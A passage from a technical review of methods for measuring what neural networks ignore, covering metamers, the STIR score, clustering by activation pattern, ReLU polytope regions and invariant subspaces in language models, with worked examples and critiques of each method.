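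The method did not work for transformers. Standard transformers shared metamers that neither looked natural nor were recognizable to other networks. Adversarially trained transformers shared metamers that looked very natural, but other networks recognized few of them. Lukas and colleagues tested recognizability on networks instead of people. They relied on Feather and colleagues' finding that recognition by networks and recognition by people are closely related. The natural-looking metamers that networks failed to recognize suggest that this relation may not hold for every kind of metamer.

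### Metamers of graph networks

The search also works for data other than images and sound. Xu and colleagues applied it to graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them. In a typical task, the network sorts scientific papers by subject, using a list of features for each paper and for the papers linked to it by citations.

The researchers kept the links fixed and searched for other features that gave the same activations in the first layer. In one standard network, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 to the originals, yet 96 percent of the papers kept their predicted subject. The similarity fell further when the researchers matched activations in deeper layers. Much of this effect occurs because d − r is large when the feature lists are long and the layers narrow. Widening the layers reduced the effect, as the formula predicts, and so did adversarial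 training, residual connections and a smoother activation function.

When the search changed the links instead of the features, the new graphs were almost identical in structure to the originals, but only about 80 percent of items kept their class. Xu and colleagues conclude that no metamers of this kind exist for the two networks they tested. Their failed search is weak evidence for that, particularly because gradient descent works best with gradual changes and links are either present or absent. Standard graph networks are known to be unable to tell some different graphs apart. For example, if all items have the same features, a ring of six items gives the same activations as two separate triangles, because every item has two identical neighbors in both cases.

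### Whether two networks ignore the same things

When Feather and colleagues showed one network's metamers to another, they counted correct labels. A second study by members of the group behind the comparison of losses, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, turned this idea into a score for representations. They call it STIR, for similarity through inverted representations. It measures how far a tested network m2 ignores the changes that a reference network m1 ignores:

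1. Take a set of images, X.
2. For each image, start from random pixels and find a metamer for m1. Call the set of metamers X'.
3. Feed both sets to m2 and compare its two sets of representations.
4. Repeat with new samples and average the results.

For the comparison in step 3, they use CKA, the 0-to-1 score for how well two sets of pairwise similarities match:

STIR(m2 | m1) = average of CKA(m2(X), m2(X')).

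Computing CKA(m1(X), m2(X)) on ordinary images, as CKA was originally used, cannot reveal what each network ignores. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are always equal in the data, and m1 outputs x1 while m2 outputs x2. The networks respond identically to every image in the data, so their CKA is 1, even though m1 ignores x2 and m2 ignores x1. A metamer for m1 has the same x1 as the original image but a random x2, so m2's responses to the metamers are unrelated to its responses to the originals, and STIR is close to 0.

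Nanda and colleagues found a similar gap in real networks. Using CIFAR-10, they trained pairs of ResNet-18s that differed only in their random starting weights, then compared the last layer before the classifier. Each row has two STIR values because each network is used in turn as the reference.

| Training of both networks | Plain CKA | STIR | Worst-case STIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.967 | 0.605, 0.562 | 0.085, 0.064 |
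| Adversarial | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 | 0.096, 0.078 |

The two standard networks are nearly the same by plain CKA, and slightly more alike than the adversarially trained pair. STIR shows that the standard networks have partly different invariances, and their predictions support this. They gave the same label to only 52 percent of one network's metamers and 35 percent of the other's, compared with about 90 percent for the adversarially trained pair.

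For the worst case, the search chooses inputs that separate the two networks, using the loss

‖m1(x') − m1(x)‖ − ‖m2(x') − m2(x)‖.

Lowering this loss keeps m1's response close to the original while pushing m2's response away. All the scores fell below 0.1, even for the adversarially trained pair. Two networks can therefore agree on almost every metamer that an ordinary search finds and still disagree strongly on others. Nanda and colleagues consider the worst case too pessimistic for comparing networks, since every pair scores low, and use the average for the rest of their study. Because this loss trades one distance against the other, a low worst-case score is convincing only if m1's response stayed nearly the same.

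A high average score can also hide differences between the metamers and their originals. CKA subtracts the average representation from each set, so it misses any change that shifts all the representations equally. If the noisy texture of the metamers shifts every m2 representation by the same amount, STIR stays at 1 even though m2 represents every metamer differently from its original. Adding a distance score from the same layer would reveal the shift.

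STIR fell with depth in standard networks but stayed high throughout adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training also raised the scores between different architectures. But when Nanda and colleagues trained ResNet-18s with three methods of adversarial training, the scores between them were mostly only around 0.5. The networks were similarly accurate and similarly resistant to attack, so testing resistance alone would not have revealed the difference in their invariances.

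STIR can also show whether an update preserves a network's invariances. The researchers trained a network on 5,000 images, then on 10,000, and so on up to 45,000, and compared each version with the previous one. The scores rose as the training set grew and then leveled off.

### Why the measure has a direction

Suppose one network responds to shape and color, and another only to shape. A metamer for the first matches the original input in both shape and color, so the second network responds to it as it did to the original. A metamer for the second matches the original in shape but can have any color, so the first network responds differently when the color changes. The second network therefore has all the invariances of the first, plus invariance to color. Plain CKA gives a single number for the pair, so it cannot show which network has the additional invariance.

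The extreme case is a constant network, which shares every invariance of every other network, although any network that responds to its input lacks some of the constant network's invariances. (The STIR score is undefined when the tested network is constant, because CKA for a constant representation is zero divided by zero.) A high STIR score in one direction may therefore mean only that the tested network ignores too much.

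When Nanda and colleagues compared an adversarially trained network with a standard one, the standard network scored 0.51 on the adversarially trained network's metamers, and the adversarially trained network scored 0.41 on the standard network's. They attribute the difference to extra invariances in standard networks that adversarial training removes. The scores for two adversarially trained networks fit this explanation. The less resistant network scored 0.93 on the more resistant one's metamers, and the more resistant network scored 0.86 on the less resistant one's.

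Feather and colleagues tested whether people ignore the same changes that a network ignores. A network that copied its input would pass this test, because its only metamer of an image is the image itself. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, worked in the opposite direction and searched for changes that people do not notice. They altered photographs step by step along directions taken from three layers of an adversarially trained ResNet50, and adjusted the size of each change according to whether participants could see it. People were less sensitive to changes in the early layer's features than to changes in the later layers' features. The researchers conclude that the early layer matches human vision less well.

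This result is compatible with the finding that people recognize early-stage metamers easily, because the two results concern different directions. Early layers ignore little, so their metamers look right to people, but these layers also respond to details that people miss. The comparison between layers depends on how one scales the changes, and Kamao and colleagues scaled each direction by how much 1,000 photographs vary along it.

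In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) studied direction on a larger scale. They used the features of 80 pretrained networks from 15 architecture families to build 1,280 models that predict brain-scan responses to pictures. They made each metamer match the predicted responses of all the models in one family, then tested it on every family. On a scale where 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated pictures, the average error was 0.09 within the same family and 0.41 in other families.

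Most of the difference between directions came from general tendencies of the families, not from particular pairs. For example, metamers made with the VGG family worked relatively well on other families, but other families' metamers worked less well on VGG. The MobileNet family showed the reverse. Some of this may be an artifact of the method, because the families ranged from 1 to 15 models, and matching 15 models restricts an image more than matching one.

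## Grouping inputs by activation pattern

Researchers can also look for invariances they did not specify in advance using only real inputs. They run a whole dataset through a layer and group inputs with similar activation patterns. An activation pattern is the set of activations an input causes in the layer, recorded either as values or only as which units are on. The layer may be invariant to any property that varies freely within a group. A search for metamers, by contrast, starts from one reference image and constructs new inputs, many of which look like noise.

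Suppose one group contains 40 photographs of mugs. If the handles point in all directions, the layer may ignore handle direction. If all the mugs are white, either the layer responds to color or the dataset has only white mugs. We therefore have to compare the variation within the group to the variation in the whole dataset. If the layer ignores handle direction and a third of all the mugs in the dataset have the handle on the left, about a third of those in the group should too.

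Carter and colleagues argue for this kind of overview in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They compare explaining one image at a time to inspecting single trees when one wants a map of the forest. Explaining one image might reveal that a layer responded to a mug's rim, but not how different the mug could have been without changing the response. The other inputs in that image's group give some idea of how much it could have varied.

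### Neural activation patterns

Bäuerle, Jönsson and Ropinski (2022), in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)*, describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Feed a set of inputs to the network and record one layer's activations.
2. If the layer is convolutional, replace each channel's grid of activations with one or two summary numbers, which removes the location information.
3. Divide each unit's activations by the largest absolute value that the unit reaches on any input.
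4. Group the inputs with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for regions where inputs lie close together.
5. Inspect the members of each group, starting with the most stable groups.

The choice of inputs in step 1 limits what the method can find. In a late layer of ResNet50 V2, one group consisted of people holding fish. Almost all of ImageNet's training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, show a person holding one, so we cannot tell from the group whether the layer ignores the person. Adding photographs of tench without people and checking whether they join the group would help. Coverage measures, such as the one that Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020) propose in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, count how many combinations of neuron activity a test set reaches, but they do not identify the missing factor. Bäuerle and colleagues also found more and finer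 groups when they used more images, so the number of groups depends on the inputs as well as the network.

Step 2 summarizes each channel, which builds in some invariance to location. The researchers tried four summaries: the channel's maximum, its minimum and maximum, its mean, and its mean and standard deviation. All four stay nearly the same when a response moves across the grid. The summary, rather than the layer, may therefore be why a group contains objects in every position, so a test of shift invariance should skip this step. The researchers found fewer groups when they skipped it.

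The choice of summary also changed the groups. In an early layer of Inception V3, grouping by the maximum put pictures with an artificial white background together with other pictures that contained white areas. Grouping by the mean split the white-background pictures into three groups, while using the mean and standard deviation together put most of them into one. Someone who used only the maximum might conclude that the layer ignores the difference between a white background and a white object.

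Step 3 stops units with large values from dominating the distances, so rescaling a unit doesn't change the groups. But it also gives a unit that barely affects the output as much weight as an important one. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) analyzes how much hidden neurons contribute to the output, because activations alone don't show what causes it.

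### What the clustering step decides

Bäuerle and colleagues chose HDBSCAN because, unlike some other algorithms, it does not need the number of groups in advance. They kept its default minimum of five inputs per group but changed one setting so that it returned the smallest, most uniform groups it could find instead of broader ones. Because these groups contain little variation, they make a layer look more sensitive and less invariant than broader groups would.

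A related algorithm, DBSCAN, needs a radius within which inputs count as neighbors. In an example from *Circuit Insights* (2025), some inputs that activate a feature belong to no group at a radius of 0.7, and the grouping changes at 0.8.

HDBSCAN also leaves out inputs whose activation patterns lie outside any dense region, which can hide a failure of invariance. Suppose a layer responds erratically to upside-down mugs. Their activation patterns would lie far from those of upright mugs and from each other, so HDBSCAN would leave them out, and the remaining group of upright mugs would not reveal the problem. The share of inputs left out is therefore worth reporting separately for each pose or other condition of interest.

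Distances become less informative as the number of units grows. If two units vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the distances between random inputs have a standard deviation of nearly half their mean. With 512 such units, it is less than 3 percent of the mean. All inputs are then almost equally far apart, and no region is much denser than another. Real activations are correlated, which weakens this effect, but the algorithm can still miss real structure in a wide layer. Reducing the number of dimensions first can help, but it may also create or destroy groups.

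### What people see in the groups

In a small network for handwritten digits, Bäuerle and colleagues found that images of the digit 1 formed three groups in the first convolutional layer's activations: upright, leaning left and leaning right. This is evidence that the layer is not invariant to tilt, the main difference between the groups.

They also traced images through several layers. In ResNet50, a picture of a moving van belonged first to a group of objects in nature, then to a group of vehicles, and finally to a group of moving vans. Early layers generally had fewer groups, and these were harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that early layers respond to simple features such as colors and line segments, and that few images share the same mixture. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) likewise describes early layers as grouping images across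 classes and deeper layers as grouping them by class.

The invariance people infer from a group depends on how they label it. In a small CIFAR-10 network, the researchers traced dog images back to a group in the first layer, which they describe as animals in the text but as brown and white animals in a caption. The layer may be invariant to color if it groups these images because they show animals, but if it groups them by color, it may not detect animals at all.

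Eight machine-learning practitioners named some of the groups without seeing the researchers' labels, and they mostly agreed. For the group of upright 1s, for example, they wrote either "straight line" or "straight one". These names are similar, but the first suggests that the layer ignores what the line stands for, while the second suggests that it doesn't. Bäuerle and colleagues warn that even a label everyone agrees on may not reflect what the network responds to. They present the method as a tool for exploration and say that it can't list everything a network has learned or evaluate the network quantitatively.

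### A test with known objects and poses

One can avoid having to name the groups by building a dataset in which the factors are known. For example, one can photograph or render 50 objects in the same four poses, with the same background and lighting, and cluster the 200 images by their activations in a layer. If each group contains one object in all four poses, this suggests that the layer is invariant to pose. If each group instead contains many objects in one pose, the layer separates poses more strongly than objects.

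Real groups will rarely be this tidy, so it helps to count pairs of images. The table gives, for each kind of pair, the percentage whose two images end up in the same group.

| Result of clustering | Same object, different pose | Different object, same pose | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 groups, one per object | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 groups, one per pose | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| One group | 100 | 100 | 100 |
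| 200 groups of one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A layer that responds identically to every input would produce the third row. It would look perfectly invariant from the first column alone, but the other columns show that it lacks selectivity. Partial invariance gives values in between. For example, if each object's front and back views form one group and its two side views form another, two of the six pairs of poses share a group, so the first column is 33 percent. Shuffling the object names among the images and recounting gives a chance baseline.

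HDBSCAN's default minimum of five inputs per group is too high for this test. Each object appears in only four poses, so every group would have to include more than one object, even if the layer were perfectly invariant. One would have to lower the minimum or add poses.

Choosing the settings by how well the groups match the objects would be circular. *HOLE* (2025) starts with every input in its own group, merges groups until only one remains, and then keeps the stage that best matches the known classes. Selecting a stage this way is reasonable for studying how a network separates classes, but in the test it would favor groups that follow objects.

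A layer can have a perfect first row and still encode the pose. Suppose activations differ by 10 between objects in some units, and by 1 between poses of the same object in another unit. The groups will match the objects, but a later layer can still read the pose from that one unit. The groups show only that changing the pose moves the representation less than changing the object does. A distance score can measure how much less.

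### Paths through several layers

In *Cluster Paths*, Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025) ran an experiment like this test, with animals and colors instead of objects and poses. They trained a network to distinguish cats from dogs using pictures in which the cats usually had a red patch and the dogs a blue one. The network was 96.5 percent accurate on similar pictures but only 54 percent accurate when the patch colors were random, so it had learned to rely on the patch.

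The k-means algorithm then divided the activations at each of four layers into two or three groups by assigning each input to the nearest of a fixed number of centers. The sequence of groups that an image belongs to is its path. One path contained 4,578 images, all but two of which had blue patches. Most were dogs, but 52 were cats, so at least 50 cats with blue patches had taken the same path as the dogs. The groups therefore followed color rather than animal. Without these cats, the two would have coincided, and it would have been impossible to tell which one the groups followed.

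Paths can also provide a score. The path agreement for a transformation t is

agreement = average over x of (number of layers where x and t(x) are in the same group) / (number of layers).

Kroeger and Bindschaedler measured this for 1,000 photographs of faces and a network that classifies hair color. All values in the table are percentages.

| Change to the image | Path agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
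| Rotation by 10 degrees | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| Scaling by up to 10 percent | 90.8 | 95.5 |
| Shift by up to 5 percent of the width and height | 80.6 | 91.1 |
| All three | 77.4 | 90.4 |

The accuracy for unaltered images was 100 percent in this experiment, although the network scored only 87 percent on its test set. So "accuracy" probably means agreement with the network's original answer, or the researchers used only images it had classified correctly.

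They conclude that the path gives earlier warning of a problem than the output does. The two columns are hard to compare, though, because one counts layers and the other counts images. Path agreement also depends on the number of groups. It is always 100 percent with one group per layer, and it tends to fall as the groups become smaller. The agreement between randomly paired images would be a baseline.

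Because k-means puts every input into a group, an unusual input goes into the nearest one even if it resembles nothing there. The method also discards distances, as Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge. An image near the boundary between two groups can switch groups after a tiny change in its activations, while an image near a center can change much more and stay in its group.

Following images through more layers produces more paths, and so smaller groups. In a vision transformer with 20 groups at each of three layers and 100 at the last, ImageNet images took 28,712 different paths. The 1,000 most common paths covered 47 percent of the images. Many of the other paths must contain too few images to show what varies freely within them.

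### Grouping the units first

Clustering inputs by a whole layer's activations puts each input in a single group, but a layer can represent several properties at once. Suppose ten units respond only to shape and ten only to color. Clustering by all twenty might produce separate groups of red mugs, blue mugs, red bowls and blue bowls. These groups would not indicate that half the units are invariant to color.

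*TreeView* (Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem by first grouping units that behave similarly across the training data into sets called factors. It then clusters the inputs separately within each factor, so every input gets one group label per factor. In the example, the shape factor would put red and blue mugs together, and the color factor would put red mugs and red bowls together.

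The researchers used these labels to fit a decision tree that imitates the network by ruling out one class after another. They tested it on a small dataset of 2,310 image regions from seven outdoor categories, each described by 19 numbers. The tree's accuracy was within two percentage points of the network's, so the labels preserved most of the information needed for the task. For each factor, they also trained a model to predict an input's group from the 19 numbers. If a number doesn't help with this prediction, the factor may be invariant to it.

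The result depends on how well the algorithm divides the units. In *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2016) clustered the neurons of image networks and found that experts wanted to correct the clusters by hand. One expert moved a neuron that detects patches of color out of a cluster of stripe detectors.

Recent work often groups the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons, which avoids the disputed idea that each neuron has a single meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) groups features that tend to be active in the same traffic scenes. It starts with 384 features, drops those that are active too rarely or too often, and links any two of the remaining 258 whose on/off activity correlates above a threshold. Features connected by a chain of links form a group, even if the features at the two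 ends are not correlated with each other. At a threshold of 0.20, this put 238 of the 258 features in a single group.

Looking at one feature at a time can also be misleading. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that language models represent concepts such as temperature, age and color along smooth curves and surfaces. A sparse autoencoder often covers such a surface with many features, each active over a small part of it. Suppose one feature is active for temperatures from 20 to 25 degrees and another from 25 to 30. Grouping by feature would then separate sentences about 24 and 26 degrees, although their representations are almost the same, and put sentences about 21 and 24 degrees together, although the layer distinguishes them.

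To recover the whole surface, Bhalla and colleagues look for features whose activity is strongly correlated or anti-correlated. They include anti-correlations because features that cover different parts of a surface are rarely active together. On artificial data, the groups they found matched the true surfaces. In language models, some features respond to more than one concept, and the researchers consider grouping features afterwards unreliable, though the best option currently available. Features can also tile the same surface in many ways, so two autoencoders trained on the same layer may produce different groups.

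Sparse autoencoders cannot make up for gaps in the data either. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if two features always occur together, no method that learns only by reconstructing the activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A person and a tench that always appear together would be an example.

A very small autoencoder can also serve as the clustering algorithm. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences that language models write while reasoning using only 5 to 50 features, so that the features capture broad kinds of reasoning instead of incidental wording. Sentences with different wording will tend to share a feature partly because there are so few features, so a shared feature is weak evidence that the model ignores wording.

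A controlled set of inputs makes groups of features easier to interpret. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) used moving gratings with known orientations and frequencies to study a transformer trained on neural recordings. The autoencoder's features were active for fewer combinations of orientation and frequency than the baseline features. Narrower responses are easier to describe, but they mean each feature is less invariant. The narrowing comes partly from the autoencoder's bias toward sparse activity.

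### Graphs and maps of a layer

Ordinary clustering draws sharp borders even where activations change gradually. Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues (2019), in *TopoAct*, instead draw the groups as a connected graph:

1. Collect a layer's activations at one random position in each of 300,000 images.
2. Divide them into 70 overlapping ranges according to the length of the activation vector.
3. Cluster the activations within each range using DBSCAN.
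4. Draw a point for each cluster, and connect two points if their clusters share members.

The graph can help distinguish a factor that doesn't affect the layer's activations from one that changes them gradually. Inputs that differ in the first kind of factor should be mixed within each cluster, while the second kind should vary along a chain of clusters. In a late layer of InceptionV1, for instance, one branch consisted mainly of bird faces whose color and texture varied along it, so the layer had not discarded the birds' color.

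Branches can also show where a network starts to separate two kinds of input. In the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, horses and deer shared a cluster that split into two branches. No earlier layer had such a clear split. In the language model BERT, the word "in" appeared on one branch when it referred to time and on another when it referred to place.

Using vector length in step 2 limits which inputs the graph can group together. If raising a picture's contrast doubles every activation, the two versions will usually fall in ranges that don't overlap, so they can't share a cluster even if later layers treat them alike. The clusters also depend on the DBSCAN radius. Rathore and colleagues calculated a suitable radius for each of nine layers of InceptionV1, with values from 260 to 1,750.

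The researchers warn that people may adjust the settings until they see what they want to see, and that no automatic method of choosing them solves this problem. They checked one result, in which the graph of a middle layer split into animal legs and human faces. They took about 86,000 activations from the surrounding region and looked at the two directions in which these varied most. The activations from the split still formed clusters separate from their neighbors. This makes it less likely that the structure was an artifact of the graph method, but the researchers say more work is needed to find out how stable their results are when the images change.

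To make an activation atlas, Carter and colleagues collected one activation vector from each of a million images and arranged the vectors in two dimensions using UMAP, an algorithm that places similar vectors near each other. They divided this map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and generated a picture to represent each average. The map of a middle layer of InceptionV1 has regions for animal heads, fur, legs, plants, buildings and text.

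An atlas gives a good overview of what a layer represents, but it is less useful for finding invariances because averaging each cell removes the variation among its members that would reveal them. The researchers note that the map can be very sensitive to UMAP's settings, and that a badly chosen cell size can hide important features. They tried k-means and DBSCAN instead, but judged the pictures worse and harder to interpret. Some paths across the map look meaningful, such as one from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but a smooth path on the flat map may not be smooth in the original activations.

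The atlas suggested hypotheses that the researchers could test. One part of it seemed to represent both the red stitching on a baseball and the teeth and pink mouth of a shark. So they added a small baseball to a picture of a gray whale, and the network's classification changed to great white shark. They tested ten such additions, each on 1,000 images, and the classification changed to the intended class in about two out of five cases.

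### Regions with exact invariances

Recording only which units are on discards most of the information in the activations, but in a ReLU network it determines an exact rule. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network only multiplies its inputs by constants and adds the results, so

f(x) = A · x + b

for some matrix A and vector b. A function of this form is called affine. All inputs with the same on/off pattern across all layers go through the same affine map. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, picture the inputs with one pattern as a polytope, a region with flat sides.

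Moving the input by v within a region gives

f(x + v) = f(x) + A · v.

If A · v is zero, the output does not change. Each region therefore has its own exact invariances, which hold until the move reaches a boundary where a unit switches.

Consider a network with two hidden units, whose output is

y = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + max(0, x1 − x2).

It has four regions:

| Units on | Output | Moves it ignores | Example |
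|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2·x1 − 1 | along (0, 1) | (2, 1) gives 3 |
| First only | x1 + x2 − 1 | along (1, −1) | (1, 2) gives 2 |
| Second only | x1 − x2 | along (1, 1) | (0, −1) gives 1 |
| Neither | 0 | all | (0, 0.5) gives 0 |

Near (2, 1), the output does not depend on x2. Moving from (2, 1) to (2, 1.5) raises the first unit by 0.5 and lowers the second by 0.5, so the output stays at 3. When x1 is 2, the output is 3 for any x2 between −1 and 2. At (2, 3), the second unit is off and the output is 4.

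Near (1, 2), the output depends on x2 but does not change along the direction (1, −1), which raises x1 and lowers x2 by the same amount. The output stays at 2 until x1 equals x2 at (1.5, 1.5). Continuing to (2, 1) switches the second unit on and raises the output to 3. One network can thus have different invariances for different inputs, and an average over the whole dataset would hide this.

The number of ignored directions is d − r, as for metamers, but within a region the formula is exact for moves of any size, not just very small ones. A classifier with 784 input pixels and ten outputs ignores at least 774 directions in every region. Few of these directions are likely to match a change that a person could name. Rotating a picture, for example, moves it along a curved path through pixel space that may cross many regions.

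### Grouping by on/off pattern

Inputs that share an on/off pattern go through the same map but can produce different outputs. In the example, both units are on for (2, 1) and (5, 1), but the outputs are 3 and 9. A difference between inputs in such a group is therefore a candidate invariance only if A sends it to zero. Grouping by activation values doesn't require this check, because anything that varies within a group is already a candidate.

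Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, group inputs by their path through the patterns of successive layers. Their algorithm works backward from the last hidden layer:

1. Put inputs with the same pattern in the last hidden layer into one group.
2. If the network gives all members of a group the same label, leave the group as it is.
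3. Otherwise, divide it according to the patterns in the layer before, provided that this makes the labels within the new groups more uniform.
4. Repeat this until no group can be usefully divided or the first layer is reached.

Craighero and colleagues grouped images by activation pattern in three networks that classify handwritten digits, each with five hidden layers. The average group had about three to five images, although the largest had up to 2,000. Misclassified images were mostly alone in their groups, while correctly classified images tended to be in much larger ones. Images that the network had learned and then forgotten during training were also mostly in small groups. The researchers suggest that large groups contain the images that are easy for the network, but describe these results as preliminary.

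These groups are imperfect evidence of invariance. The algorithm uses the network's own labels to decide when to stop, so it favors groups with uniform labels. If it stops at the last layer, the members of a group share only that layer's pattern. They may have different patterns in earlier layers, in which case no single affine map connects all of them to the output. The exact invariances described above apply only to inputs whose patterns match in every layer.

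Requiring a match in every layer would make most groups even smaller. The largest of the three networks has 160 hidden units, each either on or off, which gives about 10⁴⁸ possible patterns. Many of these cannot occur in practice, but Black and colleagues note that the number of regions still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In a large network, almost every image is therefore likely to have its own pattern.

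One remedy is to group patterns that are similar rather than identical. Black and colleagues cluster patterns with HDBSCAN, using the Hamming distance, which is the number of units that differ between two patterns. They expect neighboring regions to have similar affine maps, and therefore similar meanings. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) finds that images of the same class tend to have similar on/off patterns. But the invariances of such a group are only approximate, because the network applies different affine maps to the group's inputs.

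The Hamming distance also gives all switches equal weight. A unit that changes from 0 to 0.01 counts as much as one that changes from 0 to 10, while a change from 0.01 to 10 does not count. Comparing the matrices A of two regions would show more directly whether they have the same invariances, but these matrices are large for images.

Many recent networks don't have exact regions of this kind. Smooth activation functions such as GELU have no sharp switch between on and off, and attention layers multiply quantities that each depend on the input. Black and colleagues suggest that regions with soft boundaries could extend the idea to smooth activation functions, but the invariances within them would only be approximate.

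## Measuring invariance in language models

The layers of language models and image networks both produce vectors, so the same scores apply to both. The transformations differ, because nobody can reword a sentence by a known amount the way a program can rotate a picture by exactly 15 degrees and rotate it back.

### Edits instead of transformations

Most changes to a text do not form a mathematical group. In *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, Chang and Chang (2025) note that rewrites that preserve meaning cannot always be applied one after another and may have no inverse. For example, changing passive voice to active works only on passive sentences. Shortening "a retired heart surgeon" to "a doctor" loses details that no later rewrite can restore, and translating a sentence into French and back often gives a different sentence. Reordering a fixed list of passages is an exception,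 because one can always restore the original order. This case matters in practice because a model that answers questions from retrieved passages may change its answer when the passages are reordered.

Edits to text also lack a natural unit of size. Counting changed words doesn't work, because adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace most of the words.

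A rewording may also accidentally change the meaning. *Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) counts "What's the deal with battery storage in renewable energy?" as a rewording of "How is battery storage characterized in renewable energy?" The casual version could also be a request to explain a controversy, so a model that responds differently to the two questions is not clearly wrong. A language model wrote these edits, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

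Perfect invariance to wording would make a language model worse at predicting the next word, because a formal letter continues differently from a text message. Researchers therefore look for this invariance in part of the representation rather than all of it.

### Why one set of edits is not enough

Consider a sentence, a paraphrase and a negation:

- "The museum is open on Sundays."
- "You can visit the museum on Sundays."
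- "The museum is not open on Sundays."

Suppose a layer with two units represents a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation as (4, 2), (5, 5) and (7, 3). The paraphrase moves the representation by (1, 3), a distance of 3.2. If unrelated sentences are typically 32 apart, dividing by 32 gives a normalized distance of 0.1, and the layer looks nearly invariant to rewording. But the negation moves the representation by (3, 1), also a distance of 3.2, so it gets the same score. The layer responds weakly to any small edit, whether or not the edit changes the meaning.

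A test therefore needs edits that keep a sentence's meaning, to check invariance, and edits that change it, to check selectivity. Some of the edits that change the meaning should be as small as adding a negation. If they all produced sentences about other subjects, a layer that responded only to the subject would pass the test.

### Searching for directions that ignore rewording

In the example, the first unit responds more to the negation and the second more to the paraphrase. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, assume that real models behave similarly. Near any given sentence, rewordings should move the representation mainly along some directions (weighted combinations of units), and changes of meaning should move it mainly along others. Keeping only the directions associated with meaning would then give a representation that changes with meaning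 but not with wording.

To find these directions, they score each candidate v by

λ(v) = average of (v · Δ)² over meaning-changing edits / average of (v · Δ)² over rewordings.

Here Δ is the change that an edit makes to the representation, and v · Δ measures how far that change goes along v. The directions with the highest scores span the invariant subspace. The museum example gives:

| Direction | Change from paraphrase | Change from negation | λ |
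|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Second unit | 3 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 3 × first unit − second unit | 0 | 8 | infinite |

The last row shows a danger of the method. With two units and one paraphrase, the activation along some direction always stays exactly the same, whatever the network has learned. In a layer with 4,096 units, any ten paraphrases leave the activations along thousands of directions unchanged. Dasgupta and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator to keep the score finite. More importantly, they test the directions on edits they did not use in the search.

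Their dataset has 1,400 original sentences, each with 20 rewordings and 20 sentences that differ in meaning. They use half of each set for the search and half for the tests. Some of the meaning-changing edits keep the topic, such as changing "What is the official language of France?" to "What is the national currency of France?" An equal number change the topic completely, for example to a question about the longest river in South America. Reporting the two kinds separately would show how much of a result depends on the topic alone.

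The researchers applied the search to nine language models, using the representation of each sentence's last token. In the example they show, from a Llama model, the highest values of λ generally rose with depth. They also measured how much of the squared distance between the average representations of two groups of sentences lay outside the subspace, and found 1 to 2.3 percent in the three groups they report. The subspace therefore contains most of the difference in meaning, but the hypothesis also requires that rewordings fall outside it, which this measurement does not show.

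### Swapping parts of a representation

To test whether the subspace affects the output, Dasgupta and colleagues split a representation into the part inside the subspace and the remainder. They replaced one of these with the corresponding part from another sentence and let the model continue. The table gives the resulting change in Llama-3-8B's next-token probabilities, measured as KL divergence.

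| Part replaced | Taken from a rewording | Taken from a sentence with another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subspace | 0.040 | 0.360 |
| Remainder | 0.138 | 0.114 |

Inside the subspace, a change of meaning had nine times the effect of a rewording. Part of this gap arises because the researchers chose directions along which rewordings differ little, so a swap between rewordings changes the representation less.

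Replacing the remainder changed the prediction about as much whether the new part came from a rewording or from a sentence with another meaning. The remainder therefore did not behave like pure wording, and Dasgupta and colleagues think it probably mixes surface form with some leftover meaning. The search finds directions that are important for meaning, but it does not separate meaning cleanly from wording.

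In a last test, the researchers used the subspaces to identify models. For each known model, they projected the representations of a prompt onto the invariant subspaces of several layers and joined the results into one vector, called a signature. They did the same for the unknown model and chose the known model with the most similar signature. Because the test compares internal states, it requires access to the model and cannot determine which model wrote a given text.

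Averaged over four model families, this identified 95.5 percent of the original models, 94.2 percent of the fine-tuned models and 92.3 percent of the distilled models, which were trained to imitate a teacher's outputs. With the principal components of the activations instead, the figures were 86.1, 84.0 and 81.3 percent. The researchers regard this as support for the geometric hypothesis, but it shows only that signatures differ between models, and signatures based on many other sets of directions could differ too. When Ahtesham and Zhong trained classifiers to distinguish a model from its fine-tuned and distilled versions, random directions worked about as well as learned ones.

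### Sparse coordinates for all sentences

Dasgupta and colleagues compute a separate subspace for each sentence, whereas Ahtesham and Zhong look for 256 directions, called invariant atoms, that work for every sentence. Each change of meaning uses at most 32 of them. Training rewards directions that can reconstruct the changes of meaning, penalizes any response to rewordings, and keeps the directions distinct from each other. A second version also adjusts each direction's strength to suit the sentence.

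Their main score is the ratio

S/T = average over meaning-changing edits of ‖a(Δ)‖² / R,

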